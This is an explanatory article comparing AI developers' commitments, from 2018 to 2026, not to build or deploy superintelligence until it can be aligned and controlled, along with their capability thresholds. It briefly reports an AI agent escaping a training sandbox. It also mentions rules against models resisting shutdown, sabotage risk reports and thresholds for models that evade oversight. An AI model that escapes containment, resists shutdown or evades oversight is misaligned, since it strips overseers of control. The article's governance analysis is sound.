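# Developers' commitments not to deploy superintelligence before it can be aligned and controlled

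## The principle and the terms it uses

Several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) accept that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system until people can reliably align and control it. Superintelligence is, roughly, AI that outperforms the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *AI progress and recommendations*, a post published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI called it obvious that no one should deploy such systems "without being able to robustly align and control them".

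OpenAI added in the same sentence that this "requires more technical work", so by its own account developers could not yet meet the condition it called obvious. Just before, it had described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. It had also said that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. OpenAI did not itself call for a slowdown, and elsewhere in the post it argued for minimal additional regulation of AI at roughly the then-current level of ability. For superintelligence, it suggested that the leading developers agree on shared safety principles, and said they would probably need to work closely with the agencies of several governments. The subject of the sentence about deployment is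 "no one", so it sets a standard for every developer and is only by implication a promise from OpenAI.

A year later the question is practical. OpenAI had expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, describes AI as already accelerating scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) relays OpenAI's account of a September incident in which an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) escaped from a training sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no way out. OpenAI responded by temporarily halting work on training and testing its strongest models.

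### What the words mean

Companies do not agree on what counts as superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who heads Microsoft's AI division, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as the point at which it goes far beyond that. In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of economic and safety proposals (Goldman, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the document reserves the term for systems that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them.

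OpenAI's definition compares a system with people who use AI assistants, so its threshold rises as the assistants improve, while Suleyman's stays fixed to what people can do. Suleyman's definition requires superiority at all tasks, whereas OpenAI's short definition doesn't specify the range of tasks. A system could plausibly be superintelligent under one company's definition and not yet under the other's, and a developer that wanted to avoid the label would have some room to do so.

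Suleyman says Microsoft is working towards "humanist superintelligence", which tends towards single domains such as medicine and, in his view, poses less severe problems of alignment and containment for that reason. Elsewhere he describes it as advanced AI whose design keeps it controllable, aligned and in the service of humanity. This is an unobjectionable aim but an awkward definition, because it makes safety part of what the term means. If a system turned out to be uncontrollable, one could say that it had never been humanist superintelligence. The principle only has force if people first decide how capable a system is, and then ask separately whether it is safe.

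Deploying a model means putting it to use. Some writers use the term only for release, or making the model available to people outside the company that built it. Others include internal use, such as having an unreleased model write the company's code or do its research. OpenAI did not specify in November 2025 which it meant. Under the narrower definition, a company could run a superintelligent system in its own data centres for months, and even have it design a successor, and this would not count as deployment.

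The remaining terms, "aligned" and "controlled", state the safety condition. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends it to pursue. Control is people's ability to monitor, restrict, correct and stop a system, whatever its objectives.

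Alignment and control can each exist without the other. A dog that longs to chase sheep but is on a strong lead is under control but not aligned, because the lead protects the sheep without changing what the dog wants. A well-trained sheepdog working on the far side of a hill, out of sight and earshot, is aligned because it is doing exactly what the shepherd wants. But it is not under control for the moment, because the shepherd would not know if it started doing something else and could not call it off.

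A dog's lead works because the owner is stronger than the dog, but humans may not be stronger than a superintelligence. Uuk and colleagues accept that enough safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control, but add that researchers dispute whether any measures could be enough for a highly capable one.

Sources also disagree about whether a perfectly aligned system would always be controllable. Uuk and colleagues hold that its developers would remain able to control it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, are less sure. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their November 2026 post, in which they write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The two sides seem to disagree partly because they expect different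 things of control. For Uuk and colleagues, developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and they can presumably steer a system aligned with their goals. But developers who cannot follow what the system is doing may not know which way to steer it, or whether it is still aligned. This is a good reason to require both alignment and control, as OpenAI's principle does.

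OpenAI's sentence also doesn't say whose intentions a superintelligent system would have to follow to count as aligned. A model that refuses a user's request because its developer trained it to refuse is aligned with the developer, but Uuk and colleagues point out that this gives the user less control over it.

Control is no easier to define. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom explain what control is. They define it broadly as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening, along with enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. A developer overseeing an AI system could fall short on any of these requirements. For example, its staff might notice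 trouble too late because they read the system's logs a day late, or notice it at once but have no means of shutting the system down.

Chin and colleagues also argue that control comes in degrees and differs between parties, so the developer may have it while the user or the public does not. They conclude that people can lose control through the behaviour of AI far below superintelligence. If so, a rule that applies only to superintelligence takes effect late. This conclusion may not fully carry over to OpenAI's principle, because their definition concerns people's control over their own affairs, whereas OpenAI wrote about controlling the systems. For example, unreliable software can frustrate a person's goals even when people can still switch it off.

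### Earlier versions, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI had been publishing conditions of this general kind since 2018, though the early ones took a different form. Its Charter, published that year, dealt with AGI, defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The clause did not require anyone to show that the resulting AGI was safe. It was meant to remove the pressure to hurry, on the assumption that a careful project with no rival close behind would take the time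 it needed.

By February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, the emphasis had moved to how developers should handle the systems themselves. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI defended gradual deployment, arguing that a series of ever stronger models would let society adapt and let the company learn while the stakes were fairly low. But it said that it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. It considered it important for developers to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, when to judge a model safe to release and when to withdraw a model already in use. It thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

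An early form of the 2025 principle appears here, but in 2023 OpenAI treated deployment mainly as a source of safety, because real use shows what a model gets wrong. That argument depends on mistakes being small enough to learn from, and the 2025 sentence covers the case where they may not be.

Superintelligence became the explicit subject on 22 May 2023, when OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company. They described superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", a phrase that The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted was not very specific. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that developers coordinate,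 perhaps by agreeing to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how far developers deploy their systems.

They wrote that the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe was "an open research question". OpenAI pledged computing power to that research in July, under the name Superalignment. They nonetheless rejected not building such systems at all. They argued that the benefits were too large, that the number of builders was growing, and that stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work either. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the principle, because if superintelligence will be built anyway, a developer that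 waits for a solution may only be leaving the decision to one that does not wait.

### The rule and what it leaves blank

The November 2025 statement has an if-then form: if a system is superintelligent, do not deploy it until people can robustly align and control it. Promises of this form are common in AI safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. A foreword to the report lists "if-then" safety commitments among the practical ways to reduce severe failures.

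To apply the principle, somebody has to judge whether a system is superintelligent and whether people can align and control it. If the judge fails to recognise a superintelligent system, the rule is never applied, and nobody is obliged to look for evidence of safety. Recognising the system but accepting weak evidence may be worse, since the system is then put into use and people trust it. By default the judge is the developer, which knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. In 2023 OpenAI looked to independent auditors and an international authority, but it named no judge in its sentence of November 2025. Writing on the same day as that sentence, Suleyman asked how certain we are that we won't lose control, "and who makes that assessment?", but did not offer an answer.

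Suleyman also argues that a superintelligence that can keep improving itself would need people to contain and align it "in perpetuity". It might pass every test and then change within months. On this reading, permission to deploy it would last only as long as it stayed aligned and controlled, so "only while" would be a better conjunction than "until". "Until" also implies that developers will eventually be able to align and control superintelligence, which may never happen. Altman and Brockman conceded this in November 2026 when they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

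The company that writes a voluntary principle can usually change it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to make sure that they have "sufficiently solved" serious alignment problems before going further. Altman also says that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns, and promises openness about when, how and why its operating principles change. There is a fair case for this flexibility, since the company now regards its early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as misplaced. But it also allows the company to drop a rule that has become inconvenient. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles no longer include the Charter's promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival, which was meant for the last stage of a race and was dropped as the race grew closer.

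The texts contain even less about breaches. The inspectorate that OpenAI's leaders imagined in May 2023 could have restricted deployment, which is the closest any of these documents comes to a sanction. The Charter, the February 2023 plan and the November 2025 post attach no consequence to breaking a commitment. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for limits shared by all developers also leaves open what would happen to a company that ignored them, as Constantin notes. Going by these documents alone, a developer that deployed a superintelligent system too early would face criticism and whatever consequences ordinary law provided.

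## What developers have promised and how firmly

Other developers have made statements like OpenAI's sentence of November 2025, but these differ in whom they bind and in what anyone could hold against a company that acted against them. Statements about drinking and driving differ in the same ways. "Drunk driving is dangerous" is an opinion. "No one should drive after drinking" is a norm, and it covers the speaker only as one person among everyone. "I won't drive home tonight" is a promise. A taxi firm has a policy if it writes down an alcohol limit, names the person who tests the drivers and says what happens to a driver who fails. If every taxi firm in town signs the same document, that is a joint pledge.

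### What an outsider can demand

When a company states an opinion, a journalist or legislator can do little more than ask for its reasons and point out that it doesn't act as if it believed what it said, because stating an opinion doesn't commit the company to do anything. If the company states a norm, they can also ask whether it follows that norm itself. A developer that says no one should deploy an uncontrollable system would look hypocritical if it deployed one. But it could reply that it had proposed a rule for everyone, the others had ignored it, and it saw no point in being the only one to comply.

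A developer that has made a promise about its own conduct can't excuse breaking it by pointing to rivals, unless the promise mentions them. An outsider only has to show that the developer did what it said it wouldn't do. How easy this is depends on the promise's wording. For example, a guest who promises not to drive "if I've had too much" still gets to decide how much is too much.

A written policy can remove some of this discretion by stating the threshold, the test and who decides. Anyone with an old version can also see what the company changed and ask why. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to levels of capability, is a well-known example.

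If a company breaks a joint pledge, the other signatories and any government that sponsored it can complain too. The company also can't reword the pledge on its own, whereas it can amend its own policy whenever it likes. But because every signatory had to agree to the wording, joint pledges tend to be general, and a precise policy at one company may restrict that company more than a vague pledge signed by twenty. The force of a statement therefore depends on its grade, which act it forbids, and under what condition.

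### Microsoft

In less than a year, Microsoft went from reflections to a first-person promise and then to a draft policy. The reflections came in the November 2025 essay on humanist superintelligence, where Suleyman writes that he has never met a developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to how to contain and align a system that keeps getting smarter than people. Until there is an answer, he wants to understand the routes "both towards and away from superintelligence". He also says people should reject any technology that fails to help humanity flourish. He comes closest to a commitment when he writes that Microsoft is "not building a superintelligence at any cost, with no limits", though a company could meet that standard by accepting a single limit.

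In December 2025, Suleyman said that Microsoft "won't continue to develop" a system that could escape human control. He also described containment and alignment as red lines, meaning requirements a system would have to meet before release. Both promises are about Microsoft's own conduct. The first would stop development because of what a system might do, while the second would allow development but delay release until the system was safe.

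Taken literally, the promise about development is very demanding. A month earlier, Suleyman had written that we don't know what might emerge from autonomous systems that constantly improve themselves. If so, nobody can rule out that such a system would run away, and the promise would bar Microsoft from developing one at all. On a looser reading, Microsoft would stop only once its staff saw signs of trouble in a particular system. The wording fits both readings, so outsiders can't tell from it when Microsoft would stop.

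Under either reading, Microsoft could still build some of what it calls superintelligence. The November essay predicts medical superintelligence within a few years. It cites Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of a set of very hard diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved at most about 20%. A system that is superhuman at diagnosis and little else probably has few ways to escape human control. It seems sensible for the promise to depend on a system's danger rather than its label, though someone then has to assess the danger of each system.

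Microsoft published the draft policy, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, for comment on 14 September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes it as a document for Microsoft's in-house AI that took five to six months to develop. The draft requires a model never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to regard any violation of the code as a failure, even if the model completes its task. The last rule is there because AI systems can go to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

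Suleyman called Microsoft's draft code of conduct a constitution of sorts and said the company would use it to train its models after six weeks of public comment. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), the 37-page draft is to guide development in 2027 and beyond. BNN Bloomberg quotes the draft as saying that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejecting the idea that models might deserve welfare or have rights. That position bears on whether shutting a model down could wrong it. But Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls the company "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status. A developer with Anthropic's view might have a moral reason to hesitate before shutting a model down, even if it decided that safety came first.

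The code is more specific than anything Suleyman had said before, but the rules that BNN Bloomberg describes apply to models. A rule that a model must never resist shutdown does not commit Microsoft to withholding a model that does. A model can break a rule it was trained to follow, and the December 2025 promise is still the more relevant text on what Microsoft would do then.

Outsiders can test parts of the code, which is a practical advantage. For example, someone with access to a Microsoft model could interrupt it halfway through a task and see whether it stops. This kind of test can't show whether a system "could run away".

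### OpenAI

OpenAI's commitments have become less firm and then firmer again. Its 2018 Charter promised outright that the company would stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it. Its sentence from November 2025 stated a norm instead. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* is worded similarly: powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". But this wording makes nobody responsible for keeping them that way, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to refrain from anything if they stop being safe.

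In the principles of April 2026, Altman uses the verb "expect" for periods of joint work on alignment, which makes them a forecast. If such a period came and OpenAI carried on regardless, Altman would have predicted badly, but it would be harder to say that OpenAI had broken a promise.

The same document has a stronger passage that is easier to overlook because it appears under the heading of empowering users. Altman writes that OpenAI has a responsibility to build and deploy AI in a way that minimises harm, including catastrophic harm, and that this "will mean erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty". The company would then relax its constraints as evidence came in. Applied to superintelligence, this is almost the rule that OpenAI had stated for everyone in 2025, since the constraints would stay in place until evidence justified relaxing them. An outsider could reasonably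 quote the passage back to the company.

However, the principles describe gradual deployment as one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out, and the example they give of a possible change is a period in which the company trades "some empowerment for more resilience". The document therefore allows for caution, but OpenAI decides case by case how much weight to give it.

Altman and Brockman made the firmest statement on 30 November 2026. As Constantin quotes it, they wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. They added that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. Since they call it a commitment, it is fair to treat it as a promise. It concerns building superintelligence, which comes before deployment and matters more than deployment if a system can do harm while still inside the company.

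But the promise is a preference between two certain outcomes. Someone can sincerely prefer never climbing a mountain to dying on it, and still set out in doubtful weather. The promise leaves open how large a chance of losing control OpenAI would accept. If its staff put the chance at 2%, the company could go ahead or hold back without contradicting what it said.

The condition has also become looser. In 2025 OpenAI wanted people to be able to align and control the systems, whereas in 2026 it wanted only to avoid humanity surrendering control over its future. Suppose a superintelligent system escaped and did serious damage for a week before engineers shut it down. OpenAI would have failed the 2025 standard but perhaps not the 2026 one, because humanity would still control its future. OpenAI has extended its rule to an earlier act but now requires less. In the post, it also calls it "imperative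 to continue building smarter AI".

### Anthropic

Anthropic's promise appears in brackets in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November (Amodei 2026). Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds to the third reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

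The remark is more radical than its placement suggests. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The worry about authoritarian states would remain in that case, and other companies might well carry on, but he makes no exception for rivals. "Stop" most naturally means that the company would give up building such AI altogether, not just keep one model off the market.

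Amodei's promise is weaker than OpenAI's 2025 norm because of its condition. Under the norm, developers should wait until they can align and control a system, so a developer that doesn't know whether it can do so has to wait. Under Amodei's promise, the same developer would carry on, because it hasn't come to believe that safety is impossible. Developers will usually be in this position, since nobody fully understands the technology.

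Amodei's general view also makes it unlikely that Anthropic will ever meet the condition. He argues that the probability of disaster isn't fixed, and that it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, the risks can become very small, though never zero. This view is plausible, and it gives developers a reason to take precautions. But if danger comes from bad choices, then an alarming test result is a reason to choose better, and it would take a great many such results to show that no choice could make AI safe. Holding back a particular model seems much more likely than stopping, but in this passage Amodei lists it as something that affects the risk, without promising to do it.

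Outsiders also can't see what a company believes. Anthropic's leaders could come to have private doubts without anyone else being able to tell that the promise now applied. Another commitment in the same essay is easier to check, because it depends on whether evaluators are present at the company. Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and staff. Amodei reports that the company has begun working with them. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Altman publicly said OpenAI would "do the same". A promise to stop could be made clearer by naming the finding that would trigger it and a person outside the company who would make that finding.

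### Meta

Meta's leaders have said more about what they want from superintelligence than about what would make them withhold it. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg says he wants to deliver superintelligence to everyone, with free versions for billions of people, and describes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argues that a small group with sole control of superintelligence would be dangerous however good its intentions, since history gives little reason to trust absolute power. In his view, wide distribution gives each person the means to pursue their own aims and prevents anyone from dominating the rest.

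This is a serious objection to the principle, because a company that withholds a superintelligent system still has it. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept one in its own data centres for years while studying its safety, the public would avoid the danger of an unsafe release but face the danger of one company holding that much power. But Zuckerberg's remedy assumes that people can direct the systems they receive. Power would be balanced among eight billion people only if each person's agent did what its owner wanted, which is what alignment means. If the systems had aims of their own, distributing them would only spread the problem. The argument therefore gives a reason to release a superintelligence soon after developers have aligned it, but hardly any reason to release it earlier.

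Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more pessimistic in a series of posts on 22 November 2026. Giella quotes him as saying he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He then said that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and criticised colleagues in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable. The quoted posts give his opinions and his view of what should happen, but they do not commit Meta to stop.

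Wang did point to two things that outsiders could ask about. He said that Meta had rigorous processes to make sure that each step was safe, and that Zuckerberg had called on all labs, expressly including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. Meta could publish the share of its computing power that goes to each purpose, and a journalist could fairly ask for the figure.

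Meta has also given an outside body a role in releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases meet them. Depending on the criteria, this could become the strictest arrangement at any of these companies or a formality. The criteria would need to be especially strict for models whose weights Meta publishes. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. Nobody can recall them once they are published, so a promise to withdraw a model that turned out to be unsafe would mean little. Meta announced the open release of one such model, Muse Glimmer, at the same time as the board's role.

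### The Seoul commitments

For many developers, the most explicit text to hold them to is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they signed together. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported in February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, bringing the total to twenty.

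The main commitment is in the fourth paragraph, where the signatories, "in the extreme", "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigations can keep its risks below the thresholds. Under an earlier paragraph, each company is to set out these thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The company then tests its models, adds safeguards where necessary, and continues only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold.

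Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to enable someone without training to make a biological weapon. Its tests show that a new model could do this, so it adds filters and tests again. If the filters work, the company may release the model. If no safeguard works, the pledge forbids releasing the model or developing it further. The pledge makes no exception for a company whose rivals have gone ahead, and it covers development as well as deployment. In both respects it is stricter than most of what the same companies have said about superintelligence since.

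The text is less strict about who decides, since each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models stay below them. Companies set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They have to explain how they arrived at the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and the text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But they may withhold details from the public where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They may also change their approaches as the science develops, if they say so publicly and give reasons.

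A larger gap is that the commitments never mention superintelligence or specify which severe risks a company must consider. They apply to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which would certainly include a superintelligent system. But a signatory could set careful thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, leave out loss of control, and still claim to have complied. The pledge therefore supports the principle only to the extent that a company chooses to count loss of control among the intolerable risks.

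This matters most for Google, xAI and the Chinese signatories. They have committed to publish a safety framework and, in extreme cases, to stop, but they have not promised to withhold superintelligence until people can align and control it. To judge whether Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would withhold such a system, an outsider first has to check whether its framework sets a threshold for loss of control. The same goes for Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other prominent Chinese developers, are not among the twenty signatories, so nobody can hold them to this pledge, though they may have made other commitments.

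On the day of Wang's warning, Elon Musk, who founded xAI (some reports now call it SpaceXAI), wrote that SpaceX had not used AI for a recent landing but would be using "a lot of SI" (superintelligence) in future. The remark, as Giella quotes it, includes no conditions on that use and no promise to wait, though one shouldn't read much into a boast on social media.

Safe Superintelligence, the company that Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, isn't on the Seoul list either. It announced itself in June 2024, a month after the summit, with safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. The company said it planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. This implies that it wouldn't release an unsafe system, since that wouldn't be the product it set out to make. But like Suleyman's definition of humanist superintelligence, the plan makes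 safety part of the goal and leaves open what happens if capabilities get ahead.

### The statements side by side

| Developer | Date | Act forbidden | Condition | Grade of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 Seoul signatories, including Google, xAI and Zhipu.ai | May 2024 (four joined in February 2025) | Developing or deploying a model | Mitigations cannot keep its risks below the company's own thresholds | Joint pledge |
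| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None stated | Safety is to stay ahead of capabilities | Stated plan |
| OpenAI | 6 November 2025 | Deploying superintelligence | Until people can robustly align and control it | Norm for everyone |
| Microsoft | 6 November 2025 | Building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits" | None stated | Promise with little content |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | Continuing to develop a system | It could run away from people | Promise |
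| Microsoft | December 2025 | Releasing a superintelligent system | Until it is contained and aligned | Promise |
| OpenAI | 26 April 2026 | Proceeding further, in certain periods | Until serious alignment problems are "sufficiently solved" | Forecast |
| Microsoft | 14 September 2026 | Resisting correction or shutdown (a rule for the model) | None; the rule always applies | Draft policy |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Continuing to build AI | The company comes to believe that building it safely is impossible | Promise |
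| Meta | 22 November 2026 | A "handover" of society to AI | None stated | Norm for everyone |
| OpenAI | 30 November 2026 | Building superintelligence | Doing so would surrender humanity's control over its future | Promise, worded as a preference |

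## Deciding when a system is capable enough for the rule to apply

OpenAI's principle applies only once someone has judged a system to be superintelligent, but a company's safety framework doesn't necessarily include a test for this. For example, the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) don't mention superintelligence.

Companies have sensible reasons for leaving out a definition of superintelligence. Nobody can test a model on nearly all intellectual work. Abilities also develop unevenly, so a model that makes discoveries in mathematics may still be a poor manager. Companies therefore set thresholds for narrower abilities that could do serious harm. Building regulations similarly state the height above which a building needs sprinklers or a second staircase, without having to define a skyscraper.

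### Automated research as the nearest threshold

The thresholds that come closest to superintelligence concern AI research, because a system that could do the work of a leading laboratory's researchers could set off recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. The company currently tests only for AI research ability, partly because current systems are well suited to that work and it is easier to assess. It also warns that faster AI research alone could make all the other dangers on its list develop very quickly.

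Under version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, a model would cross the threshold if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. This could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI itself improved. In April, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic explained that it meant the second, which is a much higher bar. If every researcher had an assistant that halved the time needed to write code, but experiments still had to queue for the same computers, researchers would write far more code while the models might improve only a little faster.

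Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, drops the reference to 2018–2024 and gives two ways of crossing the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is for Anthropic to see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible and substantial cause. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without such help, whichever is faster.

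Because progress in AI compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that doubled its rate of progress would make an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

The July revision also addressed the case where AI tools make research far faster than it would otherwise be, but ideas are getting harder to find, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But a company could then depend on AI for much of its research without triggering the second test, and the pace could jump if whatever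 was slowing progress went away. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the first, High, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches the second, Critical, if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in about four weeks.

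The two companies could therefore classify the same situation differently. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic's threshold would probably be met, but OpenAI's speed test for the Critical level would not. OpenAI's test also relies on months of past results, whereas Anthropic can act on what it expects, which gives an earlier warning but is easier to dispute.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the company doesn't say how much faster. It reaches another when it could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. The framework's closest equivalent to a threshold for loss of control is a pair of exploratory levels for models that might understand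 and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control.

### From tests to a decision

Under OpenAI's framework, staff first run automated tests on a model as a proxy for the dangerous ability, because such tests are quick to repeat. If the scores are high enough, experts examine the model more closely. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

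Anthropic relies less on fixed tests. In October 2024, it stopped using tests specified in advance because it thought they might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It also dropped its requirement of a sixfold margin between a model and a threshold, because nobody could predict the right margin with confidence. Instead, staff had to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Under the current policy, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the decision.

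This flexibility lets the company use its best current tests, but it makes the outcome depend more on judgement. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold then in force. That threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, was lower than the "two years into one" threshold. Even so, the company said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

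A model that can't complete a simple research task obviously can't replace a junior researcher. But once a model completes nearly every task in the test, staff have to judge how much of the job the test left out, such as noticing that an experiment is pointless. Driving examiners face the same problem, because a learner who makes no mistakes for half an hour might still be dangerous in snow.

Anthropic responded sensibly to the doubt about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6. The report covered much the same risks as the case Anthropic would have had to make if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic did some of the required work without conceding that the requirement applied.

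Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4. It set the threshold for automated research at the level of large, top-tier teams and moved the danger of sabotage to a separate threshold. A critic could say that Anthropic raised the research threshold just as it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached the old one. The sabotage threshold weakens this criticism, because it applies once widely trusted systems with access to sensitive assets could plausibly do lasting damage.

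Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on automated research, which the independent evaluator METR reviewed with access to a private version and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But it doubts the company's conclusion that those models had not crossed the new early warning threshold, and considers it plausible that they already had.

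According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic then wrote in a 10 November filing to the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this decision on the overall pace of its work and the abilities it expected later models to have, not on its observations of existing models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document about that model's abilities and risks, is dated 9 November and reports that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

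As Zinner notes, both can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where Anthropic's research is going. But a rule about deploying systems is hard to apply here. If the forecast is right, the company has crossed its own threshold for recursive self-improvement, yet there is no particular system it has to withhold. Meeting the threshold also doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop, since its promises to delay depend partly on its competitors. The advantage of this approach is that it can give warning before a dangerous model exists.

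### Perplexity as a yardstick

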